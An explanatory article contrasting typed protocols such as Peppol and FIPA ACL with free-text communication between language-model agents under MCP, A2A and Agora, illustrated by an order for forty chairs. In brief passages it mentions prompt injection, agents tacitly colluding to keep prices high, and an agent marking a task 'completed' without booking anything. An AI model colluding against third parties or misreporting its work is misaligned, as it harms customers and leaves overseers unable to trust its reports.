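# How AI agents that talk to each other differ from conventional computer-to-computer communication, and the risks this brings

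## Fixed-format messages and free-text messages between machines

Computers exchange messages constantly. A browser requests a page from a server, a bank's system confirms a payment, and a hospital's purchasing software orders gloves from a supplier. In almost all of these exchanges, the developers on both sides worked out beforehand which messages could occur and wrote code to handle each one. Software written this way is a *conventional program*.

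More recently, developers have connected language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, to tools such as databases, e-mail accounts and web browsers. An *agent* is a language model connected to tools and memory, which chooses its own steps towards a goal someone has given it. Agents can send each other ordinary sentences, and the receiving agent works out what they mean and what to do about them. Two or more agents whose actions or messages affect one another form a *multi-agent system*, whether or not anyone planned it. Their *joint behaviour*, what the group does as a whole, can differ from what anyone built or told each agent to do. Some of the risks come from the free text, while others have existed since the first computer networks, and to tell them apart we need to understand both kinds of message fairly exactly.

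### What a protocol fixes

A *protocol* is a set of rules, agreed in advance, for the form, meaning and order of the messages that machines exchange. Gerard Holzmann's textbook chapter *Protocol Structure* (1991) begins with an example in which computer A sends a text file to a printer attached to computer B. The file travels only one way, but the machines need a two-way channel so that B can signal A to stop sending when the printer runs out of paper. This works only if both machines already interpret the "stop" message the same way and follow the same procedure afterwards. Holzmann therefore includes five things in a complete specification: the service the protocol provides, its assumptions about the environment, the vocabulary of messages, the encoding of each message, and the procedure rules for who may send what and when. He writes that the procedure rules are the hardest part to design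 and verify.

A working example is Peppol, a family of specifications that European public bodies and their suppliers use for electronic purchasing. OpenPeppol's *28 ordering*, which covers orders and the replies to them, fixes the form of a date (year, month, day, no time zone) and requires a unit code with every quantity. It fixes meaning through code lists, with standardised definitions that both sides can look up. It also fixes the sequence by requiring each reply to refer to exactly one order. To catch errors, Peppol publishes 34 checks for an order, each with an identifier and a flag, "fatal" or "warning". One check requires the order's specification identifier to begin with a set string that ends in "order:3", so the receiving software can identify which edition of the rules the sender followed.

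### How an agent handles a message

An agent has no list of expected messages. Its model produces each output from a *context*, which is all the text the model is given at that point, including messages from other agents. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle: the agent receives a task as text, writes a plan, acts through a tool, observes the result and plans again. A surrounding program passes the context to the model. If the model's output has the form of a tool call, typically a short snippet with named fields, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. In the experiments in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), this loop could run for up to ten rounds.

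A message from another agent joins the model's context. Most models distinguish only a few kinds of input, such as the developer's standing instructions and the human user's words, and have no separate slot for messages from another agent. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) put the other agent's words in the human user's slot, marked them with the prefix "[other agent]:", and explained the prefix in a sentence in the standing instructions.

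Developers can add more structure than that. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a message format with fields for sender, receiver and time, and a type field with eight allowed values, including "request", "propose" and "reject". These fields form the *envelope*, the part of a message that follows a defined standard. The *content*, which the sender writes, is a plain string of natural language. Message languages from KQML in the 1990s to today's Agent2Agent standard divide messages in a similar way. In the guide's code, a short function turns the sender, type and content into a few lines of text for the receiving model. Code can check the type field when a message arrives, but the model receives the type as part of the same text as the content. This is also why prompt injection is possible, where a model is given text as information but follows it as an instruction.

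The same message can lead to different actions, mainly because the rest of the context differs. If a buyer writes "we need these fairly soon", a seller's agent with a complaint about a late delivery in its context might ask for a firm date, while an identical agent without the complaint might book the order for the following week. Conventional programs also respond according to stored data, such as stock levels, but their developers chose which data affect the response, whereas anything in an agent's context can affect it.

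A model's output also depends on chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every *token* (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next, and the program picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely token. At temperature 0 it should always pick the most likely one, so the same prompt should always produce the same output. In practice the output can still vary. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) points to the way graphics processors run calculations concurrently, and adds that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports tests of two small, older models. With the same prompt at temperature 0, GPT-4o mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. At temperature 0.7 almost every run gave a new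 answer.

These percentages count differences in wording, but two differently worded replies may both confirm the same order. In *Validating Formal Specifications*, GPT-5 did the same job three times, writing test cases for software requirements, and its success rate stayed close to 96% each time. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that model calls don't all need to repeat exactly, as long as the variation doesn't affect the outcome of the process. For an order of chairs, the outcome is the item, the number, the price and the date.

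### Forty chairs, ordered twice

Suppose a training centre wants 40 chairs in October 2026. Its purchasing program and the supplier's sales program are both conventional and use Peppol. The word in brackets after each step shows what determines the meaning at that step.

1. An employee picks item SC-200 from the supplier's catalogue, enters 40, and chooses Friday 30 October as the last delivery date. (Interpretation, by a person, before any message exists.)
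2. The purchasing program writes the order: item number, quantity 40 with a unit code, price 85.00 euros, line total 3,400.00 euros, delivery period ending 2026-10-30. (Code.)
3. The supplier's side runs the checks. The quantity may not be negative, the order must use a single currency, and quantity times price must equal the line total. If the total reads 3,040.00, the order fails a rule with the flag "fatal". (Code.)
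4. The sales program looks up the stock of SC-200 and applies whatever rule its developers wrote. (Code.)
5. The program sends one of four reply codes. AB means that the order has arrived and awaits processing, RE that the seller rejects it, AP that the seller accepts it as it stands, and CA that the seller accepts it with changes. (Code.)

With only 32 chairs in stock, the sales program may reply CA (conditionally accepted) and change the quantity or delivery period, but only if an earlier contract between the two firms permits such changes. Otherwise it rejects the order and should give a reason. Under Peppol's rules, it is a fatal error to leave order lines out of a CA reply or include them in an AB (acknowledged) reply. Accepting the order concludes a contract, while rejecting it leaves neither side with any obligation.

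A receiver uses one kind of message to refuse a sale and another to report that a message was faulty. Nemhandel's *OIOUBL BIS Message Level Response*, a Danish specification, covers the second kind. It gives two examples of orders that a receiver would reject. In one, the subtotals do not add up. In the other, the sender put information in a free-text field although the specification prescribes a data structure for it.

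The checks don't catch every error. If the employee types 400 instead of 40, the sums still agree and the order passes. An order line with no quantity produces only a warning. Peppol also allows free text in some places. A buyer without catalogue numbers may describe the goods in words, and the specification's sample text value is "5% allowance when paid within 30 days". A conventional program stores and displays such text, and a person decides what it commits anyone to. A typed protocol therefore still requires interpretation, but only in known places.

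Now both firms use agents. The buyer's agent, whose goal is to furnish the training room, writes: "We need 40 chairs, same as last year's if you still have them, by month's end if possible."

1. The network delivers the text, and the supplier's program adds it to the context of the seller's agent. (Code, for the envelope only.)
2. The agent searches past orders for "last year's" chairs. It finds two: 40 stackable chairs in March and 12 with armrests in November. It takes the stackable ones. (The search is code. The choice is interpretation.)
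3. The agent settles on a date. 31 October 2026 is a Saturday, so "month's end" could mean Friday the 30th, the Saturday itself or, to a relaxed reader, Monday 2 November. (Interpretation.)
4. The stock tool returns 32. Depending on how it reads "if possible", the agent can offer 32 chairs now and eight later, offer 40 of another model, book all 40 for November, decline, or ask. (Interpretation.)
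5. The agent writes: "32 by the 30th, the other eight a week later. Shall I go ahead?" The buyer's agent answers: "That should work, thanks." The seller's agent treats this as acceptance. (Interpretation, on both sides.)
6. The seller's agent calls the supplier's order tool with an item number, two quantities and two dates. The tool would refuse "month's end" as a date and accepts 2026-10-30. (Code.)

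The last step is as strict as anything in Peppol, but the agents have already made every decision that mattered, and the tool can check only the form of the result. If the buyer's agent meant "that should work, I'll confirm with my manager", the order book now contains a valid order that nobody placed. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 protocols for agents and found that transport and message formats are mature, but few protocols have any mechanism for clarifying a request or confirming what it meant. In the paper's example, the instruction "Book a flight to Springfield" arrives intact and parses correctly, but nothing in the protocol prompts the agent to ask which Springfield. The agent may still ask, depending on its model and instructions.

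The free-text version has advantages, though. The two agents arrived at a split delivery in two messages, whereas the conventional programs needed either a prior contract clause or a rejection and a new order. An agent with the size of the training room in its context might also query an order for 400 chairs, which no Peppol rule would catch. *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (Xing, Topaloglu and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that fixed structures break when one side changes its internal data model, whereas two sides that exchange natural language can each translate it into whatever structure they use. The paper also describes the risk of "semantic drift", in which context goes missing or a term changes its meaning on the way. To counter this, it proposes restoring some structure through labels, references to defined entities and local validation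 rules.

### How many messages are possible

Counting the possible messages gives a sense of the scale, though a misleading one. A format with three fields and ten allowed values in each permits 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 messages, and a tester can try them all. A 50-token text drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can be any of 100,000^50 = 10^250 strings.

That figure greatly overstates the difference. Nearly all of those strings are gibberish. If, on average, ten of the 100,000 tokens would continue a sensible message at each position, 10^50 messages remain, and many of them are paraphrases of one another. Typed formats also allow more messages than they seem to. An order with 10,000 possible items, 9,999 possible quantities and 365 possible dates permits about 36 billion messages. Adding a 127-character notes field, with 95 printable characters to choose from at each place, raises that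 total above 10^250 too.

The two systems differ in how much of the message can change what the receiver does next. The conventional program copies the note onto the delivery slip and takes the same steps whatever the note contains. With the agent, the words "if possible" alone can determine whether 40 chairs or 32 go on the lorry.

This affects testing. With 32 chairs in stock, the code treats every quantity from 1 to 32 alike, so a tester who reads the code can try 32 and 33 and be fairly confident about the rest, without trying all 36 billion orders. Testers can't find such a boundary by reading a language model. Sander and colleagues note that minor variations in a prompt can produce entirely different outputs, and *Quantifying non deterministic drift* gives a rough measure. Slightly altering the inputs, still at temperature 0, raised the share of distinct outputs from 24% to 57% for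 GPT-4o mini and from 9% to 27% for Llama 3.1 8B. These are again differences in wording, so they don't measure how often a paraphrased order would lead to a different delivery. Testers of agents have to estimate such things by sampling. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* has a sensible design for this, with ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so that any variation between runs must come from the model.

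| | Fixed-format messages between conventional programs | Free text between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Specification and code settle it in advance; free-text fields go to a person | The receiving model settles it on arrival, from the message and the rest of its context |
| Repeatability | Same message, same stored data and same code normally give the same reply | Wording often varies between runs; the action may vary too, and any change in context can alter it |
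| Range of replies | A short list, such as Peppol's four codes for an order | Any text, and any call to a tool that the agent has |
| Handling of errors | A malformed message gets a defined error reply; a well-formed mistake passes | Hardly any text counts as malformed; the agent may ask, guess, or notice a mistake that no rule covers |
| Testing | Testers read the code and try the boundary cases | Testers run many samples and estimate how often each action occurs |
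| Logs | Terse, but an engineer can rerun the code on the logged message | Readable by anyone, sometimes with written reasons, but a rerun may turn out differently |

The row on logs is less one-sided than the others. An agent's *transcript*, the record of its run, contains its actions, their results and sometimes its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. A manager at the training centre could read there why the seller's agent chose Friday. A file of reply codes would not contain the reason, so she would need a programmer to find it in the code. But the programmer's explanation would hold for every order of the same kind, while the transcript covers only one run and the reasons written in it may be incomplete or wrong.

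### Troubles that conventional systems already had

Conventional systems also fail as groups, in ways that no single program's developers intended. According to Holzmann, protocol designers find it hard to avoid rules that leave out a case or contradict each other. Other faults arise when programs run at the same time. In a deadlock, each side waits for the other. If the centre's program pays only after a confirmation and the supplier's program confirms only after payment, the chairs never arrive, even though both programs follow their rules. In a race condition, the result depends on which of two messages arrives first. In a cascade, one failure causes the next, as when an overloaded server drops out and its traffic overloads the server beside it.

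Holzmann's best example of a hidden flaw comes from a computer manufacturer's manual, by way of a paper that W. C. Lynch published in 1968. Two machines send each other text over a telephone line, one character per message, and each message also reports whether the last reception was clean. The manual has two rules:

- After a clean reception, attach a positive acknowledgement to the next message; after a garbled one, attach a negative acknowledgement.
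- If the other side's acknowledgement was negative, or its message arrived garbled, send the old character again; otherwise send a new one.

This scheme looks complete, but it can fail when noise on the line garbles two messages in a row. Suppose machine A receives the character "z" correctly, but noise garbles A's positive acknowledgement and then B's request for a repeat, which carries "z" a second time. A and B each follow the rules, so B sends "z" a third time, and this copy arrives intact. A cannot tell whether it is a duplicate or a new character, because the noise destroyed the message containing that information. Lynch remarked that the scheme would work "almost" all of the time, which makes the flaw hard to catch.

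Agents can have all of these problems too. Two agents can each wait for the other's go-ahead, just as two programs can, and "month's end" is an ordinary ambiguous specification. But the fault Lynch described came from two written rules, and a patient reader could trace it to them. Holzmann wants designers to write rules formally so that automated tools can prove them correct. The exchange about the chairs has no comparable set of rules to check. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes a similar trade-off between the older formal languages for agents, whose messages machines could verify, and natural language, which can express more.

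### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, Cooperative AI Foundation, February 2025) gives the most widely useful classification of what can go wrong among agents. It sorts failures by whether the agents' goals agree and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* occurs when agents with compatible goals fail to act together successfully. For example, two agents arranging a delivery of chairs both want it to go smoothly, but one means Friday and the other sends the lorry on Saturday, when the building is locked.

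*Conflict* arises between agents that have different goals but could still both gain. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome that the agents could have replaced with one better for at least one of them and worse for none. Conflict in this sense includes a case where the buyer's agent bluffs about a rival offer and the seller's agent ends the negotiation, although both would have accepted 80 euros a chair.

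*Collusion* is cooperation between agents that harms a third party or breaks the rules the agents work under. Two suppliers' agents would be colluding if they kept the price of chairs high between them, and the collusion would be tacit if they did so without communicating with each other. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems grow more capable. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, because greater skill in pursuing a goal can make the outcome worse.

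An experiment on driving illustrates miscoordination. The experimenters trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and a second copy on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Another model described each traffic scene to both. The specially trained pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), against 2 of 40 (5%) for a pair without the special training. The result shows that agents can share a goal and still fail to coordinate, but it depends very little on language. Two conventional programs with "pull right" and "pull left" in their code would have blocked the ambulance just as often. The experiment also gave the drivers no chance to agree on a side first, as agents that exchange free text could.

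Hammond and colleagues identify seven risk factors behind the three failures: information asymmetries (one agent has information that another lacks), network effects (a small change in the agents or their connections alters the whole group), selection pressures (training and competition favour bad behaviour), destabilising dynamics (agents that adapt to each other fall into feedback loops), problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (the group acquires abilities or goals that no member has), and multi-agent security (new openings for attack). The factors overlap, and they do not claim that the list is exhaustive.

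This scheme does not refer to the format of the messages. Hammond and colleagues say that many of the risks also apply to simpler systems, and one of their case studies is the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading helped to drive American share prices down and up again within minutes. A label such as "collusion" therefore doesn't show whether free text and its interpretation contributed to a failure. The evidence was also thin in early 2025. *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of the publication, acknowledged that most of the dynamics it described had not yet emerged.

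## From KQML to Agent2Agent: what standards for agent messages fix and leave open

Researchers began to standardise messages between "agents" in the early 1990s, some thirty years before agents were built on language models. The early agents were conventional programs, but their developers wanted them to be able to ask each other for facts and offer or refuse to do jobs, whatever the subject, whereas an order format such as Peppol's covers only orders. A general standard has to define what a program does when it sends a word like "agree", which turned out to be difficult.

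### Messages defined by beliefs and intentions

KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, was the first of these languages to become well known. Each KQML message carries a *performative*, a label for what the sender is doing with the content, such as "ask" or "tell". The content "the chairs are in stock" is a statement if the label is "tell" and a question if it is "ask". The idea comes from speech-act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language that treats speaking as a kind of action. For example, a person who says "I promise" makes a promise by saying it.

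The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a group of companies and universities, then drew up a successor called FIPA ACL, for Agent Communication Language. The *Communicative Act Library Specification* (FIPA, 2002) lists 22 performatives. "Inform" passes on a statement as true, "request" asks the receiver to do something, and "propose", "agree" and "refuse" do roughly what their names suggest. The lecture notes *ACL & Protocols* explain "failure" as a report that someone tried an action and did not succeed, and "not-understood" as a reply to something the receiver could not make sense of.

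In this format, a buyer's program could ask a supplier's program for the 40 chairs like this:

```
(request
  :sender (agent-identifier :name buyer)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name supplier))
  :content "((action (agent-identifier :name supplier)
              (deliver SC-200 40 training-room)))"
  :language fipa-sl
  :protocol fipa-request
  :reply-with order40)
```

The performative comes first. The `:protocol` field names the sequence of messages the exchange follows, and `:reply-with` gives a label that the reply must repeat. Even the content is in a formal language, FIPA-SL, so a parser can find the action, the item and the number without interpreting any English. The two programs still need a common definition of "deliver". Developers had to write a shared vocabulary, called an ontology, for each field of business.

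Suppose the supplier's program answers "agree". FIPA defines that answer in logic, as an "inform" about the sender's own intention. Write α for the statement "the supplier intends to deliver the chairs once condition φ holds", B for belief, and s and b for the two programs. The definition has two parts:

- **Precondition:** B<sub>s</sub> α ∧ ¬B<sub>s</sub>(Bif<sub>b</sub> α ∨ Uif<sub>b</sub> α). The supplier's program believes α. It does not believe that the buyer's program already has a view on α, either a settled one (Bif) or an inclination one way or the other (Uif).
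- **Expected effect:** B<sub>b</sub> α. The buyer's program comes to believe α.

The effect is only what the sender hopes for. University lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) describe a similar, earlier definition of "request", which Cohen and Perrault published in 1979. In that definition, the speaker wants the hearer to do something, believes that the hearer can do it, and believes that the hearer believes so too. Afterwards the hearer believes that the speaker wants it done, but may not do it.

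Under FIPA's definition, "cancel" only tells the supplier's program that the buyer's program no longer intends the delivery to happen. To stop the lorry, the buyer's program has to send a separate request, which the supplier's program can ignore.

FIPA made the definitions binding. Developers had to implement only one performative, "not-understood", but a program could send "agree", for example, only if it held the beliefs and intention specified in the definition.

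### The objection that nobody can check

Suppose the supplier's program sends "agree" and the chairs never come. Whether the program broke the standard depends on what it intended when it sent the message, and the buyer has no access to that intention.

Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist who later also worked on Agora (below), pressed this point in 1998. A standard is of limited use unless someone can test whether a program conforms to it, and nobody knew how to do that for FIPA's definitions. Even the full source code wouldn't be enough, because FIPA gave no rule for deciding which variables and branches in it amount to an intention. Munindar Singh, another computer scientist, made a related objection the same year, arguing that a language for programs with different owners needs public meanings because the owners may compete and have no reason to assume sincerity.

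The definitions could still guide a developer who wanted to use the words properly, but software could carry FIPA messages without acting on their defined meaning. According to the *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide*, JADE, a software platform for running such programs, did not explicitly take that meaning into account. The add-on was meant to change this. One of its checks stops a program from sending an "inform" whose content is an action rather than a statement. This check is useful, but it only tests the message's form, so an insincere "agree" with the right kind of content would pass.

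Singh and others proposed defining messages by *public commitments* instead. A commitment has a debtor, a creditor, something owed and often a condition. If the supplier's program sends "agree", the supplier owes the buyer 40 chairs by 30 October, provided the buyer pays. Delivery discharges the commitment, and the buyer can also release the supplier from it. If neither happens by the deadline, the supplier has broken the commitment. Anyone with the messages and the delivery records can tell which happened.

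Peppol's replies already work much like this, since accepting an order concludes a contract. The approach requires both sides to agree beforehand which message creates which commitment, and to have a record of deliveries that both trust. It also doesn't explain why a commitment was broken. A supplier who never meant to deliver and one whose warehouse burned down have broken the same commitment, although a buyer would want to treat them differently.

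### What the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent fix

Language models removed much of the need for a formal content language, because an agent can accept a request in plain English. The newer standards therefore focus on how messages are packaged and delivered.

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect models to tools and data. An MCP server offers a list of tools, each with a description and a schema that specifies the named inputs and their types. An agent's software reads the list and calls a tool using JSON-RPC 2.0, a fixed format for requests to run a named function in another program. In the story of the chairs, the supplier's order tool could sit behind an MCP server, and its schema could be why the tool rejects "month's end" as a date. But Yuan and colleagues point out that a schema guarantees only form. A tool called `book_flight` can list every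 input correctly while the agent and the tool's developers differ on what a booking includes.

Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) in 2025 for messages between agents, including those of different organisations. Based on Yuan and colleagues' April 2026 description of it, an order for the chairs would go roughly as follows.

1. The buyer's agent fetches the supplier's *agent card*, a small file at a web address. The card lists the agent's name, what it can do, where to send messages and how to prove one's identity.
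2. The buyer's software authenticates itself, for example with an access token.
3. The buyer's agent sends a message made up of one or more *parts*, which can hold text, structured data or files.
4. The supplier's software opens a *task* with its own identifier and a state, such as pending, working, completed, failed or cancelled.
5. If the request is unclear, the supplier's agent can send a question back before it acts.
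6. The supplier's software sends updates while the task runs. At the end it sets a final state and may attach results, such as an order confirmation.

The message in step 3 might look like this, in simplified form:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": "17",
  "method": "message/send",
  "params": {
    "message": {
      "role": "user",
      "parts": [
        { "text": "We need 40 chairs, same as last year's if you
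                   still have them, by month's end if possible." },
        { "data": { "quantity": 40, "latest": "2026-10-30" } }
      ],
      "metadata": { "priority": "high" }
    }
  }
}
```

| Field | What software can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `jsonrpc`, `id` | The format version is right and the reply quotes the same number | Nothing that affects the order |
| `method` | The name is one that the standard defines | What the sender is doing: ordering, enquiring or bargaining |
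| `role` | The value is an allowed one | Whether the sender has authority to buy |
| `text` part | It is a string of characters | Which chairs, which day, and what "if possible" permits |
| `data` part | It is well formed and, if the firms share a schema, 40 is a number and the date exists | Whether 32 chairs would do, and which part counts when the parts disagree |
| `metadata` | It is well formed | What "high" priority obliges anyone to do |

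The two parts of this message disagree. The data part gives 30 October as the latest date, but the text presents the end of the month as a preference. The receiving agent has to weigh the two. Yuan and colleagues criticise the loose definition of "parts" and "metadata" because different agents can interpret the same field differently, and developers then write extra code to compensate.

The envelope also lacks FIPA's performative, so when the seller's agent writes "32 by the 30th, the other eight a week later", no field marks this as a proposal. Developers can add such a label, as in the previous section's format with eight message types, but then the model has to choose it. Yuan and colleagues warn that a model may label a proposal as an "inform". The buyer's agent could then treat the message as information and not reply, while the seller's agent waits for an answer.

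### What a conformance test establishes

A conformance test sends prepared messages to software and compares its replies with the standard. For A2A, the test can check that the agent card has its required fields, that an unknown method gets the right error code, and that every task has its own identifier and a permitted state. Two firms that have never dealt with each other need all of this before their agents can exchange anything.

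But passing the test doesn't show how an agent interprets a sentence. Two sellers' agents could interpret "if possible" differently and both return valid tasks in valid states. A third might set its task to "completed" without having booked anything, and it would also pass a test that checks only the messages. "Completed" is the sender's report, much as FIPA's "agree" was, so somebody has to look in the order book to verify it.

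A tester could also place trial orders and check what each agent books. As with any test of an agent, the result would be an estimate. It would apply only to the model and instructions tested, and a supplier could replace either the next day without updating the agent card.

### Three layers and 18 protocols

Yuan and colleagues divide a protocol's work into three layers. The communication layer delivers messages, the syntactic layer makes them parseable, and the semantic layer helps both sides interpret them the same way. They rated 18 protocols on nine features, three per layer, according to whether each protocol's support for the feature was explicit, partial, or little to none.

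The protocols did best on communication. Most run over ordinary web connections, so they inherit encryption and delivery that already work. Their weak point is error reporting. Many rely on web error codes, which were made for missing pages and crashed servers. If an agent refuses an order because of its firm's policy, the error may look like a technical fault, and the buyer's agent can't tell whether to try again. In 2002, FIPA had separate performatives for "refuse", "failure" and "not-understood".

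Syntax was also fairly strong, at least for the message envelope. Most of the protocols define the form of a message and many define the stages of a task, but they specify the content more loosely. Yuan and colleagues describe "schema drift", in which a field such as a user number silently changes from an integer to a string. A conventional program would often stop with an error. A language model may work out some meaning for the malformed data and carry on, so the mistake appears later and somewhere else.

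On meaning, the weakest layer, MCP got the lowest mark for all three features: clarifying a request, keeping a shared context and verifying an interpretation. The survey singles out A2A, Agora and the research protocol PXP as more explicit. PXP, made for people and language models that analyse data together, is the closest of the three to the old performatives. Every PXP message has a prediction, an explanation and one of five tags, including "ratify", "revise" and "reject". After the opening message, a fixed rule picks the tag by comparing the sender's prediction and explanation with those it has just received.

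The survey is not quite consistent about A2A. Early on, it groups A2A with MCP among protocols that do not specify how agents should resolve an ambiguity. Later, it gives A2A full marks for clarification and shows it resolving the request for a flight to Springfield. Both descriptions can be true, because A2A gives an agent a way to ask which Springfield is meant but leaves the model to decide whether to ask. That is better than having no way to ask, but full marks don't guarantee that an agent will do so. Yuan and colleagues also based their marks mainly on specifications and stated design goals, so the marks don't measure how often real agents misunderstand each other.

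Sander and colleagues, writing in June 2026, sorted nine protocols by design rather than by quality. They included only open-source protocols with working code, active maintenance and some sign of adoption, which they checked in July 2025.

| Dimension | How the nine protocols divide |
|---|---|
| Who is at the other end | Other agents for six; tools and data for MCP and agents.json; both for LMOS |
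| What the messages carry | Text and structured data for seven; structured data only for MCP and agents.json |
| Memory within a session | Seven keep it; MCP and agents.json do not |
| How agents find each other | Central registry for four; an address known beforehand for four; several methods for LMOS |
| Message formats | One fixed format for two; several prepared formats for five; formats negotiated during use for Agora and ANP |

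All seven agent-to-agent protocols that Sander and colleagues examined permit both free text and structured data. This finding depends on their selection rules, though. They left out AITP, which has typed messages for payments and approvals, because its code had only 20 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. AITP is among the designs in Yuan and colleagues' survey that are closest to Singh's commitments, because its payment messages specify the payee, the amount and how to authorise the payment.

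Sander and colleagues also found that the protocols they examined largely lacked privacy safeguards, compliance checks and policy enforcement. If the buyer's agent explains that one chair needs armrests because of an employee's back operation, the message can be valid under A2A and still disclose the operation to the supplier. The firms have to prevent such disclosures in their own software and settle separately who is responsible for an agent's promises.

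### Agora: free text first, fixed routines later

As a middle course, agents can start in plain language and agree on a format once they notice that they keep having the same conversation. Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) built such a system, Agora, which they describe in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*. They start from a trade-off between the range of messages a protocol allows, the cost of running it and the human work needed to support it. Free text allows almost any message with little human work, but it requires paying for a model call at each end. A fixed interface is cheap to run, but programmers have to build it.

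An Agora message contains a body, a *hash* and a list of places to download a *protocol document*. The document describes a message format in plain text, and the hash is a short code computed from that text, so any change to the text gives a different code. The receiving agent uses the hash to look for a routine that handles the format. If it has one, the routine answers without a model call. If not, the agent can download the document and let its model answer, or have the model write a routine for next time. An empty hash means that the body is in ordinary language. Agents also return to ordinary language when a routine fails.

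Marro and colleagues first tried this with two agents. One, running on Llama 3 405B, managed bookings for guided tours in London and had to warn customers about heavy rain. The other, running on GPT-4o, had a weather database. They began with a question and an answer in English. Then the tour agent proposed a format that took a date and a place and returned temperature, precipitation and weather condition. The weather agent specified the order of year, month and day, the units (degrees Celsius and millimetres), and four permitted conditions ("sunny", "cloudy", "rainy", "snowy"). The tour agent accepted, and each agent wrote a routine for its own side.

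Negotiating the format and writing the routines cost $0.043 in model calls, while one exchange in English cost $0.020 on average, so the format saves money from the third use onward. If we ignore the very small cost of running the code, a hundred exchanges would cost $2 in English and $0.043 with the format.

The format they agreed on prevents confusion between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but it leaves other meanings as open as before. The place is still a string, so a request for the weather in "Springfield" would pass every check of form without identifying which Springfield is meant. The tour agent needed to know about heavy rain, but the format gives only one precipitation figure for the whole day. Twelve millimetres could mean a day of drizzle or an hour of heavy rain in the middle of a tour. The weather agent might have mentioned the difference in free text, but once the routines take over,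 the format has no field for it.

The larger trial had 100 agents running on three models. Eighty-five were assistants with errands such as booking a room or ordering food, and 15 offered services. Together they handled 1,000 requests. An assistant looked for an existing format after three exchanges of the same type with the same service, and started negotiating one after five. A service asked to negotiate after ten exchanges in ordinary language with any agents. Agents shared the finished documents through three databases, so they could use formats that others had negotiated.

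The whole run cost 7.67 dollars with Agora, against 36.23 dollars for the same requests in free text only. Ordinary language still accounted for 54% of Agora's cost. Checking whether an existing format would work took 22%, writing routines 17% and negotiation 6%. The trial suited Agora because a few assistants sent a large share of the requests, and fixed formats save most when requests repeat often. These costs don't show whether the routines made more or fewer mistakes than the conversations they replaced.

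Marro and colleagues say that self-organising protocols emerged. In their main example, an assistant orders food from a restaurant's agent, which asks a delivery service's agent for a driver, and the delivery agent checks the traffic with a fourth agent. No agent had an overview of the chain. However, the researchers had set up the links between the agents. They told the delivery agent where to find the traffic agent, though not how to phrase a request to it, and they chose the thresholds for negotiating. Some coordination did therefore emerge, but only in the message formats and their spread through the network.

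Conventional programs could have run every one of those finished formats, and in a sense they did, since a routine is conventional code written by a language model. The agents' contribution was to write the specification and both implementations without a programmer. For an outsider reconstructing an exchange, this is in some ways better than free text, because the hash identifies exactly which rules the message was sent under, and anyone with the document can read them. But the hash doesn't prove that either routine follows the document. Each agent wrote its own routine, so an auditor would need the code from both sides.

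Sander and colleagues class Agora as a prototype that is not ready for production. One other protocol in their sample, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), also lets agents negotiate formats while they work. They expect several protocols to settle into layers, with rigid ones such as MCP used for calling tools and negotiable ones such as Agora for complex discussions, but they consider the overhead of negotiation a serious loss of efficiency. Yuan and colleagues recommend Agora for nearly the opposite purpose, recurring exchanges whose meaning is stable. The costs in the two trials support Yuan and colleagues, because spending 0.043 dollars on negotiation is wasteful for a single conversation but worthwhile for a question asked every day.

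## Pricing programs: fixed rules, learning algorithms and language-model agents

Programs can influence each other without exchanging messages. Online sellers post prices publicly, so one seller's program can read a rival's price and adjust its own, and the rival's program can then respond. Developers have built pricing programs with fixed rules, with learning algorithms and, more recently, with language models. The task is the same each time, so comparing the three kinds helps show which risks are old and which came with language models.

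### A book for 23 million dollars

In spring 2011, a biologist looking on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic, could choose between 15 used copies, from $35.54, and two new ones, from $1,730,045.91. Michael Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how he watched the new copies get dearer every day until he had worked out the rules behind their prices:

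- Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook.
- Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

One full cycle therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684, a rise of about 27% a day. Over three cycles that gives 1.2684³ ≈ 2.04, so the prices doubled roughly every three days. Early in Eisen's watch, bordeebook's copy cost $3,536,675.57. Eight cycles would multiply that by about 6.70 to give $23.70 million, close to the highest price he recorded, $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

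Eisen inferred the rules from the prices without seeing any code. RealClearMarkets' *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011) reports that neither Amazon nor the sellers answered CNN's requests for comment, so the sellers' reasons are guesswork. Eisen thought that profnath wanted to undercut other sellers slightly, and that bordeebook did not own a copy and had to charge enough to buy one if an order came in. The two multipliers explain the prices whatever the reasons were. Anyone who had read both rules beforehand could have predicted the spiral, because prices rise without limit whenever the product of the multipliers exceeds 1. If bordeebook had used 1.001, the product would have been about 0.9993 and the prices would have fallen slowly. A maximum price in either program would also have stopped the climb.

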